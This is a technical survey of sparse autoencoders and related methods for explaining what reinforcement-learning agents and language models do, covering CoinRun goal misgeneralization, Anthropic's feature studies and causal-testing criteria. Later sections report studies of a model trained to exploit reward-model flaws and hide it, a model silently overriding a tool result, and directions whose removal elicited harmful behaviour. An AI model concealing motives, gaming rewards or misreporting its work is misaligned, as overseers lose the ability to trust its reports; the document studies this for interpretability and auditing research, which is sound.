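# Sparse autoencoder features as explanations of what reinforcement-learning agents do

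## Agents, activations and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a short list of active features. A person, or a second model, can then look at the inputs on which a feature is active and describe it in a few words, such as "enemy ahead", "French text" or "gripper about to close". Early sparse autoencoders worked directly on images and found features such as edges, according to *Position* (2025), a paper on what the technique is good for. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) helped bring the technique to language models, and researchers have since tried it on agents, which act in an environment and learn from the results. A feature with a convincing label can look like a reason for what an agent does even if it only accompanies the behaviour. To tell whether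 it is a reason, one needs to know how such agents learn and what a sparse autoencoder optimises.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen, and takes an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In modern systems it is a neural network, and in a game with a few legal moves its last layer gives a probability for each move. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting state to success, failure or the step limit. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an online primer on key concepts in the field, lists "trajectory" and "rollout" as other names for an episode.

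Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with a discount on later ones. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a final reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the quicker route scores slightly better. The value function gives the return an agent can expect from a given state onwards if it keeps to its policy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes reward as a measure of immediate performance and value as a measure of long-run performance. Many agents have two outputs, an "actor" that gives the action and a "critic" that estimates the value. The critic's estimate guides the actor's training.

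The way episodes come about matters a good deal for anyone who wants to study an agent afterwards. If s stands for a state and a for an action, the probability of an episode τ under a policy π is

P(τ | π) = P(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

At each step, the environment contributes one P term and the policy contributes one π term. If a researcher records an agent's internal activity over a thousand episodes, the policy therefore affects which situations the sample includes. An agent that never turns back in a level yields no data on what its network does when it faces the other way. Further training changes the policy and therefore the sample, as does any intervention in the network during an episode. By contrast, when a researcher runs a language model over a fixed collection of text, the text stays the same whatever the model predicts.

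### The moved coin

CoinRun is a platform game from Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a version in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which also ended the episode. The agents learned from pixels, starting from scratch, on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, using proximal policy optimization, a common actor-critic algorithm. By the end of training, they got through the levels competently and reached the coin.

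Then the researchers moved the coin to a random place within the agent's reach. The agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the hazards. This happened consistently across training runs with different random seeds. On the original levels, "goes for the coin" and "goes to the right" had predicted the same behaviour, so no score on those levels could have distinguished them.

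The agents collected some coins by accident, because a coin often lies on the path to the right. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. The real agents missed it somewhat less often, so the coin may have influenced them a little. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents went for the moved coin far more often.

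The researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization. The agent remains capable outside its training conditions but earns little reward, because it behaves as if it had a different goal. Getting stuck or walking into an enemy is instead a failure of capability. To make the distinction precise, they ask which of two hypotheses better explains an observed path: a mixture of agents, each pursuing some reward function, or a mixture of "devices", which are fixed rules from observation to action. A policy misgeneralizes if its test reward is low and its paths are more probable under the agent hypothesis. In a small grid world, they could calculate the probabilities under both hypotheses. The probability of being agent-like was 0.9999 for paths that led to the goal's old location and 0.0674 for paths that wandered at random after the starting point changed. The calculation soon becomes intractable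 in larger environments. It also uses only behaviour, so it can't show what in the network produces that behaviour.

Agents behaved similarly outside CoinRun. In a maze game, agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents trained to reach a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials.

"Goes to the right" is one label for the agent's behaviour, but the agent might instead have been heading for the wall beside which the coin used to lie. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept moving right. The critic's value estimate, however, was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere over 950 images, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. In a typical episode with the permeable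 wall, the estimate peaked while the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the agent kept going. In these agents the actor and the critic both use the output of one shared convolutional network. A feature found in the shared layers might therefore affect the value estimate but not the action, even if "end wall" accurately described when it was active.

### Superposition

Moving a coin tests an agent through its behaviour. The alternative is to look at its activations, the vectors of numbers that its layers produce for each input. Interpreting each neuron separately often fails, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

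The main explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In the simplest model, an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, and each weight is the strength of that feature. Only two directions can be at right angles to each other in a two-dimensional space, so a third must overlap with at least one of them. Reading off one feature then picks up some of another. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only when feature directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover every feature to a stated accuracy. The overlap condition excludes the case where two features are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons. Every neuron then responds to both features, but the features do not interfere and a rotation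 separates them completely.

Features can overlap with little error when they are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Shi and colleagues show this with two features that share one number, h. The first adds 1 to h when present and the second subtracts 1. A decoder can read a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second, and it errs only when both are present and cancel out. If each is present independently with probability p, the decoder recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 95% for p = 0.05. The best purely linear decoder recovers only half, however rare the features are. Researchers often look for a chosen fact in activations by training a probe, a simple and usually linear model, to read it. Because linear decoders have this limit, a poor score from a linear probe does not prove that the fact is missing.

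*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small trained networks but cautioned that it was very unclear what would generalize to real ones. That caution applies to agents too, because a network that only has to play one simple game may have fewer things to represent than a language model, and less need to represent them in superposition.

### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few overlapping directions, one can try to recover the directions from a large collection of activations. A sparse autoencoder does this with an encoder and a decoder. In the standard version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the encoder turns an activation x into a code z, a list of feature strengths:

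z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Here E is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU sets every negative number to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

x̂ = Dz + b

The columns of D are the feature directions, and together they form the dictionary. It usually has many more columns than x has dimensions. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

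The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, called an L1 penalty, is the total strength of the features multiplied by λ.

Suppose a dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with no offset, and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). The code (1.2, 1.6, 0) rebuilds the activation exactly, since 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6). So does the code (0, 0, 2), since 2 × (0.6, 0.8) is the same vector. The penalty is 2.8λ for the first code and 2.0λ for the second, so training pushes toward the second, which uses only one feature.

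Suppose, for illustration, that the first direction stands for "coin ahead" and the second for "end wall ahead". On levels where the coin is always against the wall, the two occur together, and using one direction for both incurs a smaller penalty than using two. The resulting feature, "coin by the wall", would fit the recorded frames very well. It would not show whether the agent's actions depended on the coin, the wall or neither, because the penalty and the data led the autoencoder to combine the two directions. An autoencoder trained on levels with scattered coins could well learn a different dictionary for the same agent.

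The L1 penalty also pulls feature strengths towards zero. In the same example with λ = 0.2, the exact code (0, 0, 2) has a loss of 0.40. The code (0, 0, 1.9) rebuilds the activation with an error of 0.01, but its penalty is only 0.38, so its loss is lower, at 0.39. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a design from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013), in which the encoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the squared error alone. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, uses this top-k variant for the same reason. The variant does not settle which features are the right ones. In the example, only the merged code can rebuild the activation when k = 1, but when k = 2 both codes can do so with zero error and therefore have the same loss.

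A low reconstruction loss does not by itself show that a sparse autoencoder has found structure in the activations. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a direction for every possible activation, and it would contain no structure. Another problem is that some features stop activating during training. In their tests, up to 90% did so without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced those activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. A more common measure compares the damage from this replacement with the damage from deleting the activations altogether, and on that measure the same autoencoder scored 98.2%.

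Features are labelled only after training. *Position* calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. The loss does not directly reward this, and it has no term for the agent's actions or reward. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations whether or not the policy uses the information in them. The same is true in Anthropic's studies of features in its language models.

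### Changing a feature

Researchers test whether a network uses a feature by changing the feature and measuring how the output changes. Ablation removes a feature's or a component's contribution from the activation. Clamping holds a feature at a chosen value while the network runs, for instance by keeping "coin ahead" high in a level without a coin. Activation patching replaces part of the network's activity on one input with the corresponding activity from another input.

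The length of an intervention on an agent affects what it can show. Changing a feature at one step can show that the feature affects the agent's choice of action at that step. In a closed-loop test, the researcher maintains the change while the agent acts, so the altered actions lead to different observations, which alter later activations. This comes closer to showing what the agent ends up doing, which is usually what people care about. The results are harder to interpret, though, because the agent may fail simply because it reaches a situation that its training never covered.

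### Three kinds of agent

Game agents like those trained on CoinRun learn from scratch through reward. Their networks are small, and any features in them arose during that training. The experimenter controls the whole environment and can replay a level with and without a change to the network, or move the coin and see how the agent responds.

A language model starts reinforcement learning after it has learned to predict a great deal of text. Its action is the next token, a word or piece of a word, and the reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check on the answer. Murphy treats a conversation with a chatbot as an episode, whose length depends on the chatbot's choices and the user's replies. A feature found in such a model after reward training may have been there before it, so researchers can learn little about reinforcement learning from the feature until they also examine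 the earlier model.

Vision-language-action robot policies start from a model trained on images and text. They take in a camera image and a written instruction, and output robot movements. They learn mainly by imitation, with training that brings their output closer to what a demonstrator did in recorded examples, usually without a reward. Most are therefore not strictly reinforcement-learning agents. They belong in the comparison because researchers have run the most detailed closed-loop tests of sparse-autoencoder features on them, and because a robot's movements determine its next camera image just as a game agent's moves determine its next screen. Those tests can show what happens when someone changes a feature while a policy is acting, but not which features training by reward produces.

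## Anthropic's feature studies in language models

Researchers who look for features in agents take much of their method and standards of evidence from work on language models. Two papers from 2023 and 2024 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did a lot to set those standards. The papers spelled out what to check before trusting a feature's label, and the same checks make sense for a game agent or a robot policy. The models they studied are long out of date, and Anthropic now also uses quite different tools.

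### A model with 512 neurons

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a very small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer alternates between attention blocks, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and blocks of neurons, which process each position separately. This one had one attention block and one block of 512 neurons. One of the neurons was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

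The researchers trained standard sparse autoencoders on the neurons' activations at 8 billion data points. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and the researchers focused mainly on one with 4,096, or eight features per neuron. Of these features, 168 were active on none of 100 million examples and another 292 on fewer than one in a million, which left 3,636 to analyse.

Anthropic's researchers had no single measure of a dictionary's quality, so they combined reconstruction error, how often features were active, toy models with known answers, and direct reading of examples. They set a stricter standard for individual features. A feature should be active mostly where its concept is present (specificity) and in most cases where the concept is present (sensitivity). It should change the model's output in a way that fits its label. No single neuron should already be equivalent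 to it, and a dictionary trained on a second model should contain a similar feature.

### The Arabic-script feature

One of the features tested in these ways was active on text in Arabic script, which is also used for Farsi and Urdu. It is a convenient test case because a computer can recognise the script from the characters alone. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 25% when the feature was barely active and 98% when its strength was above 5. "Arabic script" is therefore a very good label for the feature's high values but a poor one for its lowest.

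Bricken and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74, over 40 million tokens, between the feature's strength and a score for how characteristic each token is of Arabic script. Both false alarms and misses lower the correlation, and the paper gives no simple rate for misses alone. Other features covered some of the misses. In a random sample, the feature was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the", and a different Arabic feature was active on exactly those. The model also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the feature typically responded only to the second, while another feature covered the first. The dictionary had spread one concept over several features, so someone who removed only this one could underestimate how much the model relied on recognising the script.

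The researchers first used the network's weights to calculate how the feature changed the likelihood of each next token, which is feasible in a one-layer model because the effect is nearly linear. The effect on most tokens was close to zero, but a small separate group, largely Arabic characters and fragments of them, became clearly more likely. Then they ablated the feature over whole passages. The model got worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens, and the only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that other scripts also use. Finally, they held features at high values while the model generated text, and the text matched the features' labels.

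These output tests are stronger evidence than the tests of when the feature is active, because the autoencoder's training does not use the model's output. Bricken and colleagues also checked whether the features only reflected patterns in the text, by shuffling their transformer's weights and training a dictionary on the shuffled network. Many of its features responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. Training the transformer had evidently added structure to the activations beyond what was in the text.

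Anyone who studied the neurons one at a time would have missed the Arabic script feature. The researchers looked at the 20 strongest examples for every neuron and found Arabic script in only one example, for one neuron. The neuron whose activity best matched the feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The feature's direction had coefficients of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons.

A second transformer, trained on the same text from a different random starting point, yielded a feature whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the original Arabic feature. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a feature and its best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Effects on output matched less well, correlating at only 0.23 for the Arabic pair, which Bricken and colleagues attribute to noise across the many tokens unrelated to either feature.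 They also call recurrence across these two models the most minimal kind one could hope for, since the models shared their design and their data.

The researchers chose Arabic script because it was an easy case. The same kind of correlation was 0.80 for a feature that responds to DNA sequences, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. They attribute the low base64 figure mostly to the scoring rule, which also counted other strings of letters and digits. A feature can score poorly because the measure of its concept is crude, and a concept like "enemy nearby" is much harder to define than a set of characters.

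### Automated labelling

Nobody could check thousands of features in this much detail, so Bricken and colleagues first had one author score a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant he couldn't form any hypothesis about what the neuron represented, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. He read examples from the full range of activation strengths, because a neuron that responds to several things often seems to respond to only one if you read only its strongest examples.

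Anthropic's researchers then automated the process with Claude. Claude receives examples of tokens on which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. Next, it uses the description to predict how active the feature is on each token of new text, without seeing the true values. The description's score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true values across 540 tokens per feature. Only the order matters, so predictions of 1, 3 and 4 for true values of 0, 2 and 7 would get a perfect score. Descriptions of features scored significantly better than descriptions of neurons.

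A high score means that the label predicts when the feature is active. It isn't evidence that the network uses the feature, because the score doesn't depend on later parts of the network. Bricken and colleagues therefore added another test, in which Claude had to judge from the description whether the feature makes a given next token more likely. Claude averaged 74% for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The equivalent test for a game agent would be whether someone can predict from the label "enemy ahead" which button press the feature promotes. This is harder than predicting which frames contain enemies, and much more informative.

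Even if every label were right, the features might cover only part of what the layer does. One measure of coverage compares two drops in the model's performance, one from replacing the layer's activations with reconstructions and one from deleting them. The 4,096 features scored 79% on this measure, and the largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, scored 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues advise taking such figures "with a significant grain of salt" because they expect a long tail of features, each adding less than the one before.

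Larger dictionaries can also divide one concept among several features, which the researchers call feature splitting. A dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, while a dictionary of 4,096 had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that decode into readable text, a distinction the researchers hadn't thought to look for. A claim such as "this agent has a single feature for enemies" therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

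### Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. This answered the obvious objection in 2023 that a one-layer model is a toy. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on residual stream activations from the middle of the network. The residual stream is a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token.

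The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, in several languages and in images, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. It activated more weakly on some other landmarks and tourist attractions. To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues had another Claude model rate about 1,000 activations per feature on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations scored well and weak ones less so. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that by this measure the label doesn't fit the median text on which the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues reply in effect that strong activations affect behaviour most. They had no rigorous way to measure sensitivity, because it is hard to generate an unbiased sample of text about an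 abstract concept.

Anthropic's work on a "code error" feature is a better example of how to label a feature. The feature was active on a misspelled variable name in a Python program, which suggested the label "Python typo". It was also active on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, so "Python" was too narrow. It was inactive on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so "typo" was too broad. It was also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs, which aren't typos. Each new input ruled out a label that had fitted all the earlier ones. An experimenter can test labels for an agent's features in the same way, by building levels in which the coin is away from the wall.

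The researchers point out that none of this shows the feature controls anything, so they clamped it, which means holding it at a chosen value. With the feature clamped to a high value, the model made up an error message for a correct program. With it clamped to a large negative value, the model was given a faulty program and predicted the output the program would have produced without the bug. When they also added the marker for a new line of code to the end of the prompt, the model rewrote the program without the mistake, though they warn that this was sensitive to details of the prompt. In a similar experiment, they clamped a feature for functions that add numbers while the model read a program that multiplies 1 by 2. The model gave the answer 3, with the explanation that the function returns a sum. With the Golden Gate feature clamped to ten times its maximum, the model began to describe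 itself as the bridge.

Setting a feature to several times its highest natural value shows what it can do to the output, but is weaker evidence of what it does in ordinary use. To study the latter, Templeton and colleagues set features to zero on ordinary prompts and measured how the next-token prediction changed. In one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played. The five features with the largest effect on the answer "Sacramento" stood for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the model had to name his team's biggest rival instead, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as one would hope.

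The Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activation strength across the prompt, and the California feature 97th. Three of the ten features with the largest effect were also among the ten most active. A quicker estimate of effect, which multiplies a feature's activation by the output's sensitivity to its direction, found eight of the ten. Templeton and colleagues describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked. Even so, it suggests that a list of the features most active when an agent makes a move may miss the ones that most affected that move.

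### Limits of the 2024 dictionaries

The reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Many features also never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. These made up about 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which therefore had only about 12 million working features.

The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how common it was. From this pattern, they estimate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features. The model may still represent a concept without its own feature by combining broader ones, such as "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York state".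 An agent's dictionary probably also lacks features for rare events, which are often the ones where an agent does something surprising.

The paper also reports features for deception, power-seeking and security flaws in code, and these got much of the attention. Templeton and colleagues say that the work does not show any feature to be useful for safety, and that a model can represent lying without lying. They trained their dictionaries on the finished, fine-tuned model, so the results can't show which features fine-tuning created or changed.

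### Explanations in sentences

Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders, and its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) include preliminary work on a new variant. But two papers from 2026 use other methods to describe activations in readable terms.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of features with ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the one under study. The "verbalizer" takes an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The "reconstructor" sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

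‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor can learn this directly from examples. The verbalizer can't, because it produces text by sampling, so the researchers trained it by reinforcement learning. The description is its action, and the reward is higher when the reconstruction error is lower. Before this stage they trained both models on summaries written by Claude, since without that step the descriptions were nonsense. Reconstructions accounted for 30% to 40% of the variance at the start of reinforcement learning and 60% to 80% at the end.

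Like the loss of a sparse autoencoder, this one does not directly reward truth or readability, so the two models could have developed a private code. To test for that, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

More seriously, the descriptions contain many false statements, including made-up quotations and names of people who don't appear in the text. The rate of such errors stayed roughly flat during training. General themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more often true. Readers can check claims about the input against the text itself, but they have no comparable way to check claims about the model's internal reasoning.

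The researchers therefore also ran interventions. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to complete a couplet about a carrot with the word "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's activation at that one token made it rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time. In another test, a prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward while the user asked for an odd one, and the model almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced more odd answers than adding a random vector did. This is better evidence than the rhyme, because the edit didn't mention odd numbers. But the behaviour was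 fragile, and it apparently didn't replicate on the public version of the model.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, describes a practical test in which an automated investigator examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Earlier researchers had trained the model on made-up documents about flaws in the reward models used to train chatbots, then taught it to exploit those flaws, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. The investigator had to find the common cause of such quirks. With natural language autoencoders, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Without them, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability methods.

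Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They produced features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The comparison is a little uneven. Both tools were trained on generic text that didn't include the made-up documents, but the natural language autoencoder began as a copy of the altered model and so inherited some of what that model had learned. Still, a real investigator could make such a copy too. A drawback of the natural language autoencoder is that its verbalizer is a large network and might infer things that the activation doesn't contain, while a sparse autoencoder's encoder is too simple to do much of that.

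### Words the model is ready to produce

The second paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, starts from the output. Its method, the Jacobian lens, asks how a small change to an activation at a given layer would alter the model's final activations at the same position and all later ones. The researchers averaged this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix J per layer. For an activation h, they then compute

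softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn final activations into scores for each token, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce at some point, averaged over many contexts. When a model read faulty code, for instance, the list reflected the bug before the model had written anything about it.

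Each word in the vocabulary gets a direction, so this is again a dictionary, but one built from average effects on output. A direction can't be included merely because it helps to reconstruct activations. The average effect may still differ from the effect in a particular case, so the researchers also intervened. When they suppressed these directions, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. According to the paper, the basic method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. The method would also need adapting for a game agent, because the agent's outputs are a handful of moves, such as "jump" and "right", which provide few labels for describing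 what led to a move.

### Output without an environment

In the 2023 and 2024 studies, the researchers fed text into a model, changed a feature and measured the next token or read a short continuation. Nothing outside the model responded, so the closest thing to feedback was the model's own text. Bricken and colleagues found that a base64 feature makes base64 tokens more likely, and those tokens keep the feature active. In variable names written in capitals, one feature responded to the words and another to the underscores, and each made the token that activates the other more likely. Training had not shaped the features to reinforce each other, because the model had trained only on existing text. The researchers suggest that such features might adapt to each other in a model trained by reinforcement learning, because its own output affects what happens next.

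By 2026 the test material had become more like the work of an agent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a calculation tool rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another, supported this. In the July paper's simulated safety tests, removing directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. Those directions came from the Jacobian lens, not a sparse autoencoder.

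Clamping the Golden Gate feature changes what a language model writes about the bridge, and the experiment ends with that text. Clamping an "enemy ahead" feature in an agent playing a platform game may make the agent jump, land somewhere it would not have been, and meet an enemy it would otherwise have passed. Even if the feature's effect on the first jump matches its label exactly, its effect on the episode could depend mostly on where the agent landed.

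## What a causal account must show beyond a label

Suppose a researcher finds a feature in a platform-game agent, labels it "end wall ahead" and offers it as the reason the agent keeps running to the right. That explanation involves four separate claims:

- Detection: the feature is active when the end wall is in view and mostly inactive otherwise.
- Dependence: the agent's choice of action depends on the feature, so changing the feature changes the action.
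- Pathway: the effect runs through the steps that the explanation names, and not through some other route to the same action.
- Prediction: the explanation correctly forecasts what the agent will do in situations that played no part in finding it.

Evidence for one claim may not establish the others. A feature can detect walls perfectly even if no later layer uses it. Changing a feature can also change the agent's action for a reason mostly unrelated to the feature's label.

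### Labels from inputs and labels from effects

Most labels describe the inputs on which a feature is most active. Such a label can be wrong if the researcher finds a feature that responds to a chosen concept but doesn't check what else activates it. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, searched DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, for a feature that was active on pictures of Brazil. They found one, but the images in a large photo collection that activated it most strongly were of lamps, so "Brazil" was a bad description of what it responded to.

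A label can instead describe what a feature does to the output. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on "cat" and "kitten" and, when strengthened, makes "cute" and "lovely" more likely. "Cats" is a reasonable label for what activates the feature, and "affectionate words" is a reasonable label for what it makes more likely.

The researchers tested the two kinds of label separately. For the input label, a language model wrote prompts that should activate the feature and near misses that shouldn't, and the label had to be right on at least 80% of each group. For the output label, they strengthened the feature and checked whether the label covered the tokens that became more likely without covering tokens that became less likely. Both labels passed for 215 of the 250 features they examined in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

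For 70.7% of those 215 features, the two labels didn't express the same concept. Most pairs were at least related. For example, one feature was active on text about tourism and promoted destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. For 7%, there was no supported connection, as with a feature that was active on the word "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst". The 70.7% depends on a strict standard, under which a feature that responds to trucks and promotes "freight" counts as a mismatch. Language models also did much of the judging. Even so, an input label is an unreliable guide to what a feature does.

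In a game agent, an output-side label would name an action, such as "promotes moving right", and many features would share that label. A more useful description includes both the input and the effect, such as "when the end wall is in view, this feature makes moving right more likely". Testing that description requires intervening on the feature in frames where it is naturally active.

### Ablation, clamping and the reconstruction error

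Let x be an activation, aᵢ the strength of feature i and dᵢ its direction in the dictionary. The autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ is never perfect, so there is an error e = x − x̂. Stevens and colleagues save this error, change the feature's strength in the code, decode the changed code and then add the error back. Because the decoder is linear, everything except the chosen feature cancels out. Ablation becomes

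x′ = x − aᵢdᵢ

and clamping the feature to a value c becomes

x′ = x + (c − aᵢ)dᵢ

Ablation is the case c = 0. If c equals the feature's natural strength, the activation doesn't change, which is a useful check on the code.

If the researcher leaves out the reconstruction error, the network receives x̂ − aᵢdᵢ. The agent might then play badly because the reconstruction is poor, regardless of what the feature does, so the fair comparison is with the same agent running on the unedited reconstruction x̂, not with the original agent.

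Adding the error back also has a drawback, because later layers can still use the error after a feature is ablated. Suppose that x = (1.0, 2.1) and that the only active feature is a "wall" feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 2. The reconstruction is (1.2, 1.6), so ablating the feature leaves the error, (−0.2, 0.5). If this error carries some information about the wall, the agent may keep responding to the wall. When other features are active, they may carry the same information, as with the features for Arabic script in Anthropic's first dictionary. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the agent ignores the concept.

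Even a clear effect from an ablation does not show how a model uses a concept. Ablation studies try to determine only whether the model uses it, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction*.

### An invented example with a coin and a wall

The agent, the feature and the numbers in this example are invented. The agent was trained on levels where the coin always lies against the end wall. In its recorded episodes, one feature is active on 200 frames. The coin is visible in 190 of them and the end wall in 188.

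"Coin ahead" therefore fits 95% of the frames and "end wall ahead" fits 94%. That two-frame difference is no reason to prefer the coin label. At least 178 of the frames show both objects, so they can't be used to choose between the labels. Recording more episodes on the same levels would mostly add more frames that show both.

The researcher now builds levels with the coin away from the wall, as Langosco and colleagues did in the original experiment. The feature is active on 90% of the frames that show only the wall and on 10% of those that show only the coin. This shows that the feature tracks the wall rather than the coin. It may still be responding to something else that always appears with the wall, such as the edge of the level, and putting a wall in the middle of a level would help test that. These results don't show whether the agent uses the feature.

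Next, the researcher ablates the feature on frames where the wall is in view. The average probability of moving right falls from 0.90 to 0.55. Subtracting a vector of the same length in a random direction lowers it only to 0.88, so a disturbance of that size doesn't normally have such a large effect. This supports the dependence claim, at least for single steps on frames like these. Testing many random directions would show how much the result varies. Ablating other features of similar strength would be a stricter test, since a random direction may mostly miss the directions that affect later layers.

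Neither test settles the pathway claim. The feature might directly raise the probability of moving right, or it might suppress a later feature for "obstacle, so jump", which leaves "right" as the most likely action. Ablation would give the same result in both cases.

The prediction claim is also untested. The researcher used the new levels to see when the feature is active, but hasn't yet compared the agent's behaviour there with a forecast. The account implies that when the wall is in view and the coin is behind the agent, the agent should keep moving right, and should do so less often if the feature is ablated. The test is most convincing if the researcher writes down the forecast first and includes situations in which "coin ahead" and "end wall ahead" imply different actions.

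### Interchange interventions

To test a pathway, a researcher must first state it precisely. In causal abstraction, this means writing the proposed explanation as a small algorithm with named intermediate variables and specifying which part of the network corresponds to each one. If the explanation is right, changing a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network should produce the same output.

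Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task whose input is two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (Y₁), whether the second pair matches (Y₂), and then whether Y₁ and Y₂ are equal. A network could also get the right answers in other ways. For example, it could memorise them, since there are only 81 possible inputs when each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon.

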